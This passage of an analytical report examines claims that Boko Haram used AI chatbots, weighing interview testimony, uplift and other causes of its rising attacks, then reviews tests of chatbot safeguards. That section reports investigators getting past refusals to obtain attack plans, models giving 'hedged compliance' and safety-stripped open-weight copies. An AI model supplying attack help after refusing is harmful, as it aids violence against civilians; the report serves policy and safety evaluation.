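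The sceptics also worry that alarmed governments will divert money and attention from other threats to AI-enabled terrorism. Earlier warnings about terrorists and new technology have a poor record. On the eve of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, British Prime Minister Tony Blair told Parliament that terrorism and weapons of mass destruction together threatened the British way of life. In 2009 President Barack Obama warned that al-Qaeda wanted to launch a cyberattack on the United States. No one has yet confidently attributed a destructive cyberattack to a terrorist organisation, and terrorists have meanwhile killed people with knives and vehicles.

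This record is a good reason not to base policy on imagined cases. It is a weaker argument against Juelich, because her cases come from people who say they saw them happen.

### Why armed groups prefer familiar methods

In CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, Daniel Byman and the computer scientist V. S. Subrahmanian expect the effect of AI on terrorism to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". CSIS published the paper on 10 July 2026, the same day as the Cambridge study. Byman later interviewed Juelich for Lawfare's podcast.

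Their main reason is that failure does terrorists serious harm. A company loses money when a new product fails, but a terrorist group whose new bomb fails wastes scarce supplies, embarrasses itself and may lead the police to the rest of its network. Testing the bomb first gives the authorities more chances to notice. Groups therefore tend to stay with cheap methods they know will work. Guns and several types of bomb accounted for more than 80 per cent of terrorist attacks in the past decade, according to Byman and Subrahmanian. They add that terrorist groups rarely include elite scientists or engineers, which limits what the groups can do with advanced technology.

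The 80 per cent figure shows which weapons terrorists used, but not how they learned to use them. If a chatbot helped someone improve a bomb, the attack would still count as a bombing. The figure is therefore good evidence against a wave of exotic AI weapons, but it provides very little information about the kind of help that Juelich's interviewees described.

The point about engineers fits Boko Haram better. The factions put the engineers they had into the AI units, but former members told Juelich that their main limitation was a shortage of people with the technical expertise to use AI well. They thought better-trained people could have got much more out of the models.

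The testimony is mixed on how willing the group is to take risks. One former commander claimed that a faction lost 18 fighters while practising a motorcycle jump. If so, that faction was clearly willing to lose fighters to an experiment. But asking a chatbot a question takes almost no effort, so a cautious commander might refuse to spend a year developing an untested weapon and still ask for help with a jammed rifle.

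Byman and Subrahmanian argue that terrorists seldom invent technology but often adapt what is already on sale or what others have shown to work. The September 11 attackers combined hijacking with suicide terrorism, two methods that already existed. In 2023 the Pakistan-based group Lashkar-e-Taiba used a drone to drop one of its members into Punjab. Chatbots were already popular consumer products when Boko Haram reportedly began using them, so the group's behaviour roughly fits this account.

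The New York Times' *How terrorist groups are using A.I. to gain an edge in battle* reports that analysts and US officials say terrorist organisations usually adopt technology "cautiously, selectively and pragmatically". It contrasts this with the eagerness that former members of Boko Haram described. The two accounts are compatible, because the factions were eager enough to set up units and bring in trainers but kept the tools away from ordinary fighters and used them largely for practical problems.

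Tricia Bacon told Byman and colleagues that al-Shabaab seemed to be somewhat behind in using AI compared with what Juelich had found in Nigeria. The United States is bombing the group at an unprecedented rate, and al-Shabaab monitors its members' phones and internet use to avoid giving away their positions. It is also still learning to use drones, and Bacon thinks any organisation would struggle to absorb two new technologies at once. She is not confident the delay will last, because the same pressure could push al-Shabaab towards AI.

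A group that adopts AI early still has to carry out its attacks. In the CSIS brief, Byman and Subrahmanian write that untrained attackers often fail because of stress, inexperience or poor logistics, and that complex operations need money, trust and experienced people. A chatbot can improve a plan but cannot provide any of these. They therefore expect less skilled attackers to become modestly more competent, but they do not expect a great increase in sophisticated attacks.

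That argument is strongest for individuals acting alone. Boko Haram already had the fighters, commanders and experience that a chatbot can't supply, so it could put better advice to use sooner. Byman and Subrahmanian themselves write that small improvements matter when a capable group is already carrying out many attacks. Suppose, for illustration, that AI turned one attack in every twenty from a failure into a success. That would rarely make a difference to someone planning a single attack, but a group that mounts 200 attacks would have ten more successes.

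They also concede that AI lets people with less training do work that used to need an expert, and that safeguards on the best-known chatbots cover only some of the models a group could use. On 26 May 2026, the model-sharing site Hugging Face offered 368,944 text-generating models for anyone to download. Most of these would be of little use to an insurgent group, but it needs only one that is good enough.

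Governments can also use AI, which is another reason the authors expect no sudden shift in the terrorists' favour. Bacon cited Mogadishu, where the Somali government has installed AI-assisted cameras that monitor vehicles, number plates and drivers. She said they had greatly reduced al-Shabaab's ability to use vehicle bombs in the city. Sambisa Forest would be much harder to monitor this way, so the example is more encouraging for north-east Nigeria's cities than for the region as a whole.

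### The Islamic State's record with new technology

Some of the sceptics' best evidence comes from how jihadists used earlier inventions. In *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits* (Hudson Institute), Clara Broekaert and Clarke use the Islamic State's record to judge what the group is likely to do with AI. Their most recent evidence is from April 2026, three months before the Cambridge study. Broekaert also co-wrote the Militant Wire analysis of AI-assisted plots, so she has not ignored the problem.

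She and Colin Clarke object to what they call technological determinism, the assumption that terrorists always adopt new technology quickly and skilfully, that security services always respond slowly, and that the result will be catastrophic. They describe a less orderly process with four phases. Terrorists first experiment, often badly. They try again as the technology and their tactics improve, and this can lead to a breakthrough. Security forces then work out a response, and each side keeps adapting to the other.

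Groups can also lose what they have learned. The Islamic State made its vehicle bombs in Iraq and Syria more lethal through years of trial and error, but their quality fell towards the end of the battle of Mosul in 2017, mainly because so many of the engineers had been killed. Those engineers had practical knowledge that a manual doesn't contain. A chatbot might help their replacements with what can be written down, but they would still have to learn the rest through practice.

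Broekaert and Clarke studied how the Islamic State's online supporters use AI. Supporters began experimenting with generative AI in about 2023, mostly to make propaganda. Some later discussed using chatbots for explosives, cyberattacks and drones, but they more often shared ideas than showed that anything had worked. In June 2025, Voice of Khorasan, the magazine of the Islamic State's branch in Afghanistan and Pakistan, called AI a religious duty for every Muslim, but its publishers soon withdrew that ruling as a mistake. The magazine's advice on AI included asking a chatbot for business ideas, such as a modest fashion label, but did not cover planning attacks.

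Broekaert and Clarke concluded that AI had so far only marginally improved what the Islamic State and its supporters already did. They found no proof that the more ambitious uses discussed online had led to real attacks. They judged that AI makes the worst imaginable attacks more severe but only moderately increases the danger from more likely ones.

They acknowledge that they searched only the open channels on the Islamic State's main chat server, not its private groups, so they couldn't tell whether anyone had shared working material there. They also expected supporters to try a new technology first and the organisation to endorse it later, as had happened before. But Juelich's interviewees said Islamic State operatives were already teaching ISWAP commanders to use chatbots in about 2023, when online supporters were only starting to make pictures with AI. If the interviewees are right,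 the supporters' conversations would have been a poor early warning.

Broekaert and Clarke also quote Daveed Gartenstein-Ross, another terrorism researcher, who admits that he and many colleagues once dismissed the danger of terrorist drones because they imagined groups trying to copy the Predator, a large American military drone. The Islamic State adapted small drones instead. Analysts who wait for terrorists to build an advanced AI weapon could make the same mistake about ordinary chatbots. This may be why Broekaert and Clarke, though sceptical, warn that small efficiencies can add up and that open-weight models let users work unobserved.

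### Jonathan Hall's remark in July 2025

A year before the Cambridge study, people could still cite the lack of cases as evidence for this view. Jonathan Hall, the UK's Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, reports to Parliament on how the country's terrorism laws are working. In *The Terrorism Acts in 2023*, he wrote that the absence of attacks enabled by generative AI "could suggest the whole issue is overblown" (Hall, 2025).

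With this remark, Hall was setting out what opponents of new laws might plausibly say, not giving his own view. He then gave a reason for acting early, which was that legislators had reacted too slowly when the internet changed terrorism. He thought nobody yet knew how much practical help AI could give an attacker. Any gains, he thought, might be incremental and would probably matter more to people acting alone. He also expected wrong answers, safeguards and the fear of surveillance to put terrorists off, at least until they could easily run models offline.

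When Hall wrote, he knew of only one case worldwide in which a chatbot appeared to have discussed an attack with the person planning it. The planner, Jaswant Singh Chail, took a crossbow to Windsor Castle on Christmas Day 2021, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II.

More cases have come to light since. DW reports that a 16-year-old in Finland used ChatGPT to help write a manifesto before stabbing classmates in May 2025. According to CSIS, Indian investigators say that the main suspect in a November 2025 bombing in Delhi learned about explosives from YouTube and ChatGPT. Neither case shows that the attacker needed AI, since the reported help in Finland was with a manifesto rather than a weapon, and the Delhi suspect also had YouTube. But the argument can no longer rely on the absence of such cases.

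The Boko Haram case is also a problem for Hall's point about surveillance. The former members say the group used online chatbots without waiting for good offline models, so fear of being watched evidently wasn't enough to stop it.

### What survives the Cambridge study

The interviews contradict the belief, which had serious supporters, that jihadists use AI only for propaganda. Thomas Hegghammer, a prominent scholar of jihadism, went further in an unpublished 2026 working paper, writing that jihadists did not appear to be using generative AI at the time. He thought this was because they had no operational need for it. Juelich's interviewees described such needs, including help with unfamiliar weapons and with trenches that had stopped an assault.

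If the former members' testimony is broadly accurate, Boko Haram's example is enough to disprove a claim about all jihadists, but it can't show that most groups use AI the same way. Propaganda could still be the most common jihadist use of AI even if all of the testimony is true.

The interviews do little to weaken the claim that AI changes terrorism gradually. On the podcast, Byman asked whether AI was revolutionary or was just making terrorists about 20 per cent better at things they already did. Bacon called it "largely an incremental shift" and estimated an improvement of 5 or 10 per cent, perhaps 20, in some activities and only in some groups. Juelich agreed with Bacon's description of the gains so far. The percentages were guesses made in conversation.

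Bacon did not rule out a larger change. Boko Haram and al-Shabaab had established ways of working before chatbots existed, so AI could only improve on them. A new group might build its training and planning around AI from the start, and she thinks it is too early to know whether it would develop faster.

Of the sceptical authors, Byman has responded to the study most directly. He called it "groundbreaking" on the podcast, and in an editor's note to Juelich's December article he wrote that Boko Haram had used AI to "make itself more deadly". The note is consistent with what he and Subrahmanian wrote in July, since a group can become deadlier gradually. But in it he also treats AI's effect on the group's violence as established, and Juelich herself has been more cautious.

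## Did AI make Boko Haram more dangerous?

Former members of Boko Haram were well placed to know whether they used chatbots, so their testimony is fairly strong evidence that the group used AI and valued it. Their testimony is weaker evidence that AI improved particular tasks, and it doesn't show that AI caused the rise in the group's attacks in 2025. It was much harder for former members to know whether chatbots made the group more dangerous, because that depends on what would have happened without the technology.

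### How reliable the testimony is

All 27 interviewees had left the group, and most were recalling events from at least a year earlier. Fighters who had learned from chatbots, foreign instructors and older commanders in the same months could easily misremember where an idea came from. Juelich also could not interview anyone who had died after following a bad answer about explosives, so the survivors' opinion of chatbots is probably a little too favourable, although some of them did mention such deaths.

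Some interviewees may have had reasons to exaggerate. A story about secret AI units makes a witness more interesting to a visiting researcher, and a former fighter may find it easier to say that AI suggested a deadly idea than to take the blame for it. Some may also have still sympathised with the group and wanted it to sound formidable. According to the ISS, many former fighters live in their communities without supervision and continue to pass information to active ones. Other interviewees probably said less than they knew, since admitting to having built bombs is risky. Nothing published shows that any of the 27 had these motives, but they would be ordinary for people in this position.

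The interviewees said that chatbots gave wrong answers and that the group was short of people who could use AI well. Someone boasting about the group would have little reason to mention either problem. It is also reassuring that former members of the two rival factions agreed, but their accounts are not completely independent. They could have met after leaving, and the same researcher questioned all of them.

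Juelich's repeat interviews are better at catching invention than honest mistakes, because someone who sincerely misremembers will probably say the same thing twice. She also knew the organisation from work unrelated to AI. *Turbulence and Stability* (Juelich, 2024), her doctoral thesis at the University of Edinburgh, examines why some civilians become embedded in militant organisations while others do not. That background makes her more likely to notice when someone describes a rank or a chain of command that never existed.

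Graig Klein, who studies terrorism at Leiden University and has also worked on jihadists' use of AI, told France 24 that the interviews supported what he had begun to find in his own research. His comments make the interviews' general account more believable, but they don't confirm any particular event in north-east Nigeria.

Digital or physical records would be much better evidence than testimony. The published coverage of the study cites no chat logs, seized laptops, or statement from the Nigerian military confirming or contradicting the accounts. In *The Handler Was the App*, Dexter Ingram, who once led the US State Department's Office of Countering Violent Extremism, calls the study "field testimony, not server logs". He takes the testimony seriously but says that no forensic evidence supports it and that there is no proof the fighters became measurably more lethal.

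AI companies could in principle check part of the story, because the interviewees described accounts and paid subscriptions. OpenAI and Anthropic neither confirmed nor denied to the Washington Examiner that Boko Haram had used their products. Their responses are hard to interpret, because the trainers' privacy software could have hidden who was using them.

A statement from the Nigerian army would also need checking. Alli (2026), in *Revitalizing Integrated Tactical Units to Combat West Africa's Irregular Militant Groups*, describes an ambush after which ISWAP claimed to have captured and executed a brigade commander. The army denied this at first, but the general turned out to be dead. An official denial that the insurgents had AI units would therefore not settle the matter, and an army that had lost several bases might even blame AI to excuse its losses.

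### From use to uplift

Even if every account of how the group used chatbots is accurate, AI could have made it much more dangerous or only slightly so. Juelich did not measure the effect and, according to HSToday, does not claim that AI enabled attacks that would otherwise have been impossible.

For a single task, uplift is a subtraction:

Uplift = chance of success with AI − chance of success with the best alternative

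How much AI helps a fighter depends on what other help he could get. In an invented example, a commander wants a captured, unfamiliar weapon working within two days. His chance of success is 60 per cent with a chatbot, 45 per cent with advice from a foreign instructor, and 10 per cent with no help. The chatbot therefore adds 50 percentage points if he would otherwise have no help, but only 15 if he could message the instructor. If he needed the weapon working within an hour, the chatbot would be less likely to succeed, but it could still add more than 15 points because the instructor might not reply in time.

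AI can also make a group less effective if its members follow a confidently worded wrong answer that an experienced bomb-maker would have rejected.

Boko Haram already had the internet, experienced commanders and contacts with jihadists abroad. A chatbot's step-by-step instructions and answers to specific questions matter most when nobody in the camp can provide them. AI therefore probably helped most with unusual problems, such as an unfamiliar captured weapon, and least with things the group had practised for years.

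Most interviewees compared what the group did with AI to what it had done earlier, which is a different comparison from the one in the formula. The former JAS commander who said AI had made explosions more powerful was comparing them with the group's previous bombs. A visiting bomb-maker or more practice might have brought the same improvement. Investigators who examine bomb sites could test at least part of the commander's claim by comparing explosions from before and after the group began using chatbots, but the coverage of the study mentions no such comparison.

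The trench episode comes closest to a before-and-after test, since ISWAP failed to cross, consulted a chatbot and later succeeded. But in between, its fighters practiced a great deal, and some died doing so. Nobody knows how many would have died, or whether the group would have found another way across, if its members had relied on the film and their own mechanics.

Laboratory tests usually compare chatbots with a search engine. Ingram cites a benchmark in which about a third of chatbot responses gave more usable help than a search engine would. A search engine is a reasonable baseline for someone acting alone, but it probably overstates how much chatbots help a group that could also ask a foreign instructor.

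Several commentators call AI a "force multiplier". In Leiden University's *AI increases the operational capabilities of terrorist groups* (2026), Klein uses the phrase to mean that AI makes existing tactics more effective without creating new forms of terrorism. Vision of Humanity's *Terror groups are using Frontier AI to improve their tactical planning* uses the same phrase and makes much the same argument. Both are probably right that AI makes existing tactics more effective, but neither gives a number, so the effect could be small or large. The interviews add examples to the limited evidence in *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats*, the May 2026 article that applied affordance theory to AI, but they don't measure the effect either.

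ASIS International attributes to the study a sentence that seems to make a stronger claim. According to that sentence, parallel improvements made possible complex operations, such as coordinated drone attacks on several sites, "that would be impossible with any single enhancement alone". If this described something Boko Haram had done with AI, it would be hard to reconcile with HSToday's account.

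In the context of the ASIS article, the sentence is more likely to illustrate how separate gains can add up than to report an actual operation, although its past tense makes it sound like a finding. It follows a general explanation of uplift and an example in which a group recruits people with aviation knowledge and studies airport security. None of the other reports on the interviews describes Boko Haram doing this. The sentence also compares several improvements with a single one, rather than a group that has AI with a group that doesn't, and foreign instructors could also provide several improvements at once. HSToday's direct statement of the study's limits is a better guide to what Juelich claims.

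### Two hundred fighters and twenty

A former fighter quoted by HSToday makes the most specific claim about tactics. He said the group once sent 200 fighters because it had a lot of strength, and 60 died. With the help of AI, he said, "we learned that it sometimes makes sense to only send 20".

In that attack, 60 of the 200 fighters died, or 30 per cent. At the same rate, a force of 20 would lose six. The group would have 54 fewer deaths without having become any better at fighting. If it needed ten of these smaller attacks to achieve what it had wanted from the large one, it would lose 60 people again.

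To infer any effect of AI, one would need at least the following figures:

- the number of fighters who died when the group sent about 20
- the number of attacks of each size, before and after the advice
- the share of those attacks that succeeded, and what the group gained from them
- the strength of the defenders each time, and the weapons and drones on both sides
- the number of fighters the commanders would have sent without a chatbot

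The last figure is the hardest to obtain because it depends on what commanders would have done without AI. Those who had just lost 60 people might well have tried smaller groups anyway. Insurgents have always fought in small units, and the idea appears in many books on guerrilla warfare.

One attack with few losses would prove little. If each of 20 fighters still had a 30 per cent risk of dying, and the deaths were independent, the group would lose three or fewer in about one attack in nine by luck alone. Deaths in battle tend to come together, when a vehicle is hit or a retreat goes wrong, so unusually good and unusually bad results would both be more common than this calculation suggests.

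Commanders are also likely to look for advice after an especially bad defeat. Because such defeats are unusual, the next attack will probably go better even if they change nothing. A commander who consulted a chatbot in between could sincerely believe that its advice caused the improvement.

Other reporting suggests small units were not the main trend. The Nigerian army had concentrated its troops in fewer, larger bases under its "Super Camp" strategy. In May 2026 an analyst told the Washington Examiner that ISWAP had adapted by gathering larger forces for single attacks, striking at night and using new drones. The former fighter said only that 20 was "sometimes" the right number, so both accounts can be true. A faction might send a small party against a patrol and several hundred fighters against a base. But if attacks on bases account for much of ISWAP's recent success, advice to send fewer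 people can't explain that part of it.

Vision of Humanity's retelling goes beyond the former fighter's account. It refers to early "attacks" by forces of 200, though the quotation describes only one. It also suggests that a smaller force with AI advice may be harder to wear down. That would be true if the small units lost a lower share of their fighters, but the former fighter did not say they did.

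### Other explanations for the group's strength

Boko Haram's violence increased. Vision of Humanity reports figures from the 2026 Global Terrorism Index, which ranks countries each year by the impact of terrorism. By that count, ISWAP's attacks rose from 20 in 2024 to 92 in 2025, and the 2025 attacks killed 384 people. Deaths from terrorism across Nigeria rose by 46 per cent to 750. The ISS count is higher, at more than 200 attacks, but its period seems to run into 2026, and organisations define attacks differently.

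The timing only weakly supports AI as an explanation. Former members said that training began in about 2023, and most of the use they described dates from 2024. Yet 2024 was the quiet year in the index. The training may have taken time to have an effect, and most of the interviewees had left the group by 2025, so they could not have said whether its use of chatbots grew that year. A delay of about a year is plausible, but it would fit almost any cause that began in 2023 or 2024.

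Better bombs and tactics should make each attack more effective. The 2025 figures work out at about four deaths per attack, but Vision of Humanity gives no death toll for ISWAP in 2024, so these figures don't show whether individual attacks became deadlier. A large rise in the number of attacks could come simply from a decision to fight more, and the ISS reports that ISWAP launched a new offensive against military camps at the beginning of 2025.

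Armed drones are the most visible new factor, but ISWAP's interest in drones long predates its reported use of chatbots. Ojo (2025) reports in *Techno-Caliphate or Terror from the Sky?* that members of the group asked jihadists in Syria about civilian drones as early as October 2014 and received instructional videos. The faction began using drones in operations against bases in 2018, and it used one in an ambush on a Nigerian convoy in June 2022, five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

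The attacks then became more ambitious. In December 2024 ISWAP attacked a forward base at Wajiroko in Borno state with drones, wounding five soldiers, but the troops held off the attack. In March 2025 an attack at Wulgo, near Lake Chad, killed 25 Cameroonian soldiers. Ojo writes that the attackers had modified cheap recreational drones to carry explosives. Reporting on the same attack, SpaceWar described a wider shift among armed groups in the region from filming with drones to attacking with them. It quoted a researcher who attributed the shift to drones becoming cheaper and easier to use.

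But armed drones can't directly account for most of the increase. The conflict monitor ACLED recorded ten uses of them by ISWAP between 2024 and 2026, according to Dutch Caribbean News' *Are 'low-cost, high-impact' drones making Sahel fighters tougher to beat?* There were 92 attacks in 2025 alone. So few recorded uses also make it unlikely that ISWAP regularly carried out coordinated drone attacks on several sites, as a literal reading of the ASIS quotation might suggest. Surveillance may have mattered more. Ojo reports that ISWAP flew two drones before it attacked a base at Marte on 12 May 2025, and the ISS reports that Cameroon's army had shot down three reconnaissance drones the day before.

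Drones may also explain some of the lower losses that former members credited to AI. An analyst quoted in Class FM's *How off-the-shelf drones are changing jihadist warfare in West Africa* said in February 2026 that drone attacks could reduce casualties among jihadists while making their attacks more effective. If a faction began using drones and chatbots in the same period, its fighters would have had trouble telling which had reduced their losses. Some interviewees also said they had used AI to improve drones, so the two causes overlap.

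Captured weapons are a simpler explanation than AI for the run of overrun bases that Samuel counted in the first half of 2025. At Marte, the insurgents killed four soldiers, took others hostage and looted the base's weapons. Each successful raid can supply the next, so a few early victories could have led to the later ones without any improvement in planning. Chatbots may still have helped the group use some of the weapons it captured.

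The effect of AI is especially hard to separate from that of foreign help, because the chatbot lessons reportedly came through foreign jihadists too. ISWAP's video of a foreign instructor teaching heavy weapons dates from December 2024, just before the 2025 offensive. The Washington Examiner, citing United Nations reports, says ISWAP also appears to have invited Islamic State trainers from the Middle East to teach drone tactics. A fair test of AI would compare ISWAP with how it would have performed after the same visits but without the chatbots. If we compared it with ISWAP before the foreigners arrived, we would credit AI with everything else they taught.

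The group's informants give it current details about military targets that a chatbot can't. The ISS writes that the factions can learn exactly how many soldiers are on duty and how they are armed. It describes commanders who send people into a community days before an attack, and undercover agents who share pictures of military targets through messaging apps. ISWAP also expects information, as well as taxes, from the farmers, herders and at least 10,000 fishers a year who enter areas it controls. These networks are old. In 2019, for example, fighters posing as deserters entered a camp of the regional military force at Mora, in Cameroon, to study its operations, and then escaped. Informants therefore help explain why the group is dangerous, but not why attacks rose so sharply in 2025, unless the networks also grew or became faster.

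An armed group can win more often because its opponents have become weaker, even if its own skills have not changed. Ojo wrote in July 2025 that forces around Lake Chad lacked equipment to stop drones and that Niger had recently left the regional military force. In February 2026, Alli described government units that insurgents repeatedly surprised and forced onto the defensive.

Boko Haram's restrictions on who could use AI could help researchers separate AI's effect from these other causes. The factions trained selected commanders, so presumably some led attacks with access to a chatbot and others without it. If investigators could establish who was trained and when, they could compare those commanders' results before and after training, then compare any change with the results of commanders who had no access in the same months. Drones, informants and the state of the army would affect both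 groups, though perhaps not equally, since the factions probably gave their best commanders the newest weapons as well as the laptops. Juelich's interviewees might supply some of the names and dates, and conflict databases already record many of the attacks.

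## Do the chatbots' safeguards hold?

The leading chatbots refuse many harmful requests, but tests in late 2025 and 2026 found that their safeguards don't reliably stop someone who keeps trying. Those tests used newer models than Boko Haram did, since most of the use that former members described dates from about 2024. Juelich's interviewees told her they had found refusals manageable at the time, but she did not test current chatbots, so her interviews don't show whether refusals would be manageable for them today.

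### What the companies say

ASIS International reports that AI companies told the New York Times in July 2026 that their safety measures had improved significantly since 2024. In August OpenAI told the Washington Examiner that its policies prohibit terrorist activity and that it designs its systems to refuse requests for help with weapons or violence. Anthropic said that it combines automated safeguards with threat intelligence teams and outside partnerships, and that "no single company can counter these threats alone".

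In November, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out investigations for Congress, released the results of a covert test of four chatbots. OpenAI replied that GAO had tested "an older version of ChatGPT" months earlier, and Google made the same point about Gemini, according to *Washington just caught 4 AI chatbots planning terror attacks* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Anthropic did not dispute that "a determined tester can get harmful content" from its system. Those three companies and SpaceXAI, which now makes Grok, told GAO that they had improved their models and safeguards since the test, according to *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (ABC News, 2026).

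GAO did not test Meta AI or DeepSeek, the other two chatbots that former members named. Meta had responded to a different test in March by saying it "took immediate steps to fix the issue identified" (Taipei Times, 2026).

OpenAI and Google fairly object that the test used older models, but the same is true of almost any published test. AI companies release new models every few months, while GAO ran its test in the spring and released the results in November. If a newer version were enough to dismiss a result, few published tests could count against a product people are using. The companies could answer more convincingly by repeating the test on their current versions and publishing the results.

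At least one change to the safeguards came too late to be covered by any of the tests described here. On 30 October OpenAI announced new limits on what ChatGPT tells users about violence and weapons, which were to start within weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026).

Others doubt that safeguards have improved much. ASIS International calls the companies' claim debatable and cites a July study by the Future of Life Institute, which found that major AI firms' safety commitments had mostly eroded since 2025. This is weak evidence about the chatbots themselves, and less useful than tests of their answers, because a company can relax its public commitments while improving its filters.

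### GAO's covert test

In spring 2026 GAO investigators posed as would-be attackers and asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok for help. They tested two of the chatbots, chosen at random, with requests about a mass-casualty bombing and the other two with requests about an attack on the electricity grid.

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, the summary of report GAO-27-108814, says that investigators' requests triggered the chatbots' safeguards every time. The chatbots refused or removed information, or the companies suspended accounts. The investigators overcame these safeguards every time with common techniques, and each chatbot produced an attack plan in under 12 hours.

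GAO then checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, including the commander of a fire department's bomb squad. It counted a plan as viable if a person "would likely be able to carry out the actions". Investigators did not try every step, and they found some mistakes, including a map with roads in the wrong places. These checks still make the test more informative than one that only counts refusals, because a chatbot can answer a dangerous question with nonsense.

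None of the information was new. According to GAO, the chatbots put it together into a workable plan within hours instead of weeks or months. Under the strict definition of uplift, this is a gain in time, and potentially a large one. But GAO's summary does not describe a second team planning the same attacks without AI, so "weeks or months" is better treated as an estimate than a measurement. Boko Haram already has experienced bomb-makers, so it would also save less time than a beginner would.

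GAO tried each chatbot only once. Lichtenberg reports that Kevin Walsh, GAO's director of IT and cybersecurity, said the tests were not "a statistically significant sample". If investigators could get past safeguards only half the time, they would still succeed in all four tests one time in 16. The result is good evidence that people can get past these safeguards, but not of how often they would. It also doesn't show which chatbot is safest, because GAO has not disclosed which one produced which plan.

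The request also differed from most of what former members described. GAO's investigators asked for complete plans for terrorist attacks, which companies try hard to block. Boko Haram's units often asked narrower questions about repairs, transport or captured equipment. Many of these were dual-use, so a chatbot might have answered them without triggering any safeguard, in which case the group would not have needed GAO's techniques.

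Even so, the test counts against part of the companies' case. They may well have improved their safeguards between 2024 and spring 2026, but not enough to stop investigators who used common techniques. To show that the safeguards had not improved at all, GAO would have had to put the same requests to a 2024 model and a current one, which it did not do.

### A benchmark of 27 models

To find out how often models refuse, researchers have to put many questions to many models. Tech Against Terrorism, a London-based non-profit, built the Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark, a standard set of tasks for comparing AI models, to do this. It published the first results on 1 July 2026 in *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026).

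Testers put almost 2,500 prompts to 27 models. The prompts covered 26 of about 150 kinds of terrorist misuse that the organisation had identified. The benchmark's director explains in *Guardrails Under Test* (Hadley, 2026) that each model had one chance to answer each prompt. Testers did not ask follow-up questions, try again after a refusal or use jailbreaks, so Hadley describes the results as a lower bound on how much help a determined user could get.

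The models refused outright in 57 per cent of cases. In another 15 per cent they began with a refusal or a warning and then supplied the content anyway, which Hadley calls "hedged compliance". A program that searches only for refusal phrases could easily count these hedged answers as safe.

Around a third of all responses gave an attacker more usable help than a web search would. To judge this, the organisation used software to run equivalent searches and collect what a competent person could find in a similar time. Graders then compared the model's answer with the search results. Assuming that outright refusals gave no such help, about three quarters of the other responses did.

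The models' safety varied widely. Anthropic's Claude and Falcon3, from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, ranked safest, with a model from the Chinese company MiniMax close behind. Two models from the French company Mistral ranked near the bottom, along with two copies of open-weight models that third parties had altered to remove the safety training. These copies complied with 89 and 100 per cent of requests.

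Refusal rates also varied by subject. Models refused about 80 per cent of prompts on explosives but only about a third of those on acquiring firearms. They complied with roughly two thirds of requests about operational security. Hadley thinks developers built safeguards around the questions they expected people to ask.

This pattern matters in Boko Haram's case because its members reported asking about operational security and logistics as well as bombs. Safeguards on explosives could improve a lot while those everyday uses stayed almost as easy. A low refusal rate on operational security isn't always a failure, though, since journalists and dissidents also need to keep their movements and messages private.

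When testers changed how they presented a request but not its technical content, the share that models answered rose from 17 to 42 per cent. Some of the prompts did not mention a harmful purpose, so a developer could reasonably dispute whether all of the 43 per cent that models did not refuse outright were safeguard failures.

The 57 per cent refusal rate is an average across 27 models, so it doesn't show how often ChatGPT or any other well-known chatbot refuses. Of those models, 23 were open-weight and only four were closed, meaning available only through the developer's own service. The average gives a model that few people use as much weight as one with hundreds of millions of users. The two altered copies lowered it further. Assuming every model received the same number of prompts, the other 25 refused about 61 per cent of the time.

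An equal split would also mean only about 90 prompts per model, so a model's measured refusal rate could easily be ten percentage points too high or too low. The benchmark can distinguish Claude from a model with no safety training, but two models ranked next to each other may not really differ.

The organisation tested only in English, so the results don't show how models respond in Hausa or Kanuri, which most Boko Haram members speak. They also don't show whether safeguards have improved since 2024, because this was the benchmark's first run. A second run with the same prompts would provide the comparison needed to test the companies' claim.

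### Ten chatbots and a teenage user

In November and December 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, worked with CNN to test ten popular chatbots as an ordinary user would meet them. Researchers created accounts posing as 13-year-old boys and presented 18 scenarios to the chatbots. The group published the results in March 2026. Eight of the ten chatbots would help plan violent attacks, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*.

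The ten chatbots included five of the six that former Boko Haram members named, all except Grok. Four of those five (ChatGPT, Gemini, Meta AI and DeepSeek) were among the eight that helped. Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused most of the time.

The chatbots' responses again varied widely. According to Voronoi, Perplexity, an AI search service, gave actionable responses in every conversation, while Claude refused in 68 per cent and assisted in 31 per cent. IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* reports that Claude also discouraged violence in 76 per cent of its responses. Character.AI, which lets users talk to invented characters, encouraged violence in seven test cases.

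A 13-year-old boy in apparent distress is a very different user from a trained member of an AI unit. Companies may have special protections for children, and a troubled child should be easier for a chatbot to recognise than an engineer asking a technical question. The results are therefore alarming evidence of how chatbots treat vulnerable teenagers, but only indirect evidence about Boko Haram. The Center also counted whether a chatbot assisted, which is a looser standard than uplift, because the user might have found the same advice with a quick search.

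Claude ranked safest in both this test and Tech Against Terrorism's benchmark, but it was also one of the four chatbots that produced attack plans for GAO. These results are consistent because the Center and Tech Against Terrorism mostly measured how a model responds to a straightforward request, while GAO measured what its investigators could get from a model after it had refused. Strong refusals might discourage a teenager who asks on impulse but only delay a group with training and time.

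### Why an average refusal rate misleads

A refusal rate describes one attempt, but an organised group can make many. If each attempt has the same chance of refusal, *r*, and the outcomes are independent, then:

Chance of at least one answer in *n* attempts = 1 − *rⁿ*

At the benchmark's average refusal rate of 57 per cent, the chance that three attempts all end in refusal is 0.57 × 0.57 × 0.57, or about 19 per cent, so the group would get at least one answer about 81 per cent of the time. The same formula gives the following results for higher refusal rates.

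| Refusal rate per attempt | 1 attempt | 3 attempts | 10 attempts | 30 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57% | 43% | 81% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 80% | 20% | 49% | 89% | over 99% |
| 95% | 5% | 14% | 40% | 79% |
| 99% | 1% | 3% | 10% | 26% |

Tests that ask each question only once understate the risk from repeated attempts. If a model refuses 95 per cent of harmful requests, someone who can make 30 independent attempts would have about a four in five chance of getting at least one answer. Improvements still matter, because raising the refusal rate to 99 per cent would cut that chance to about one in four.

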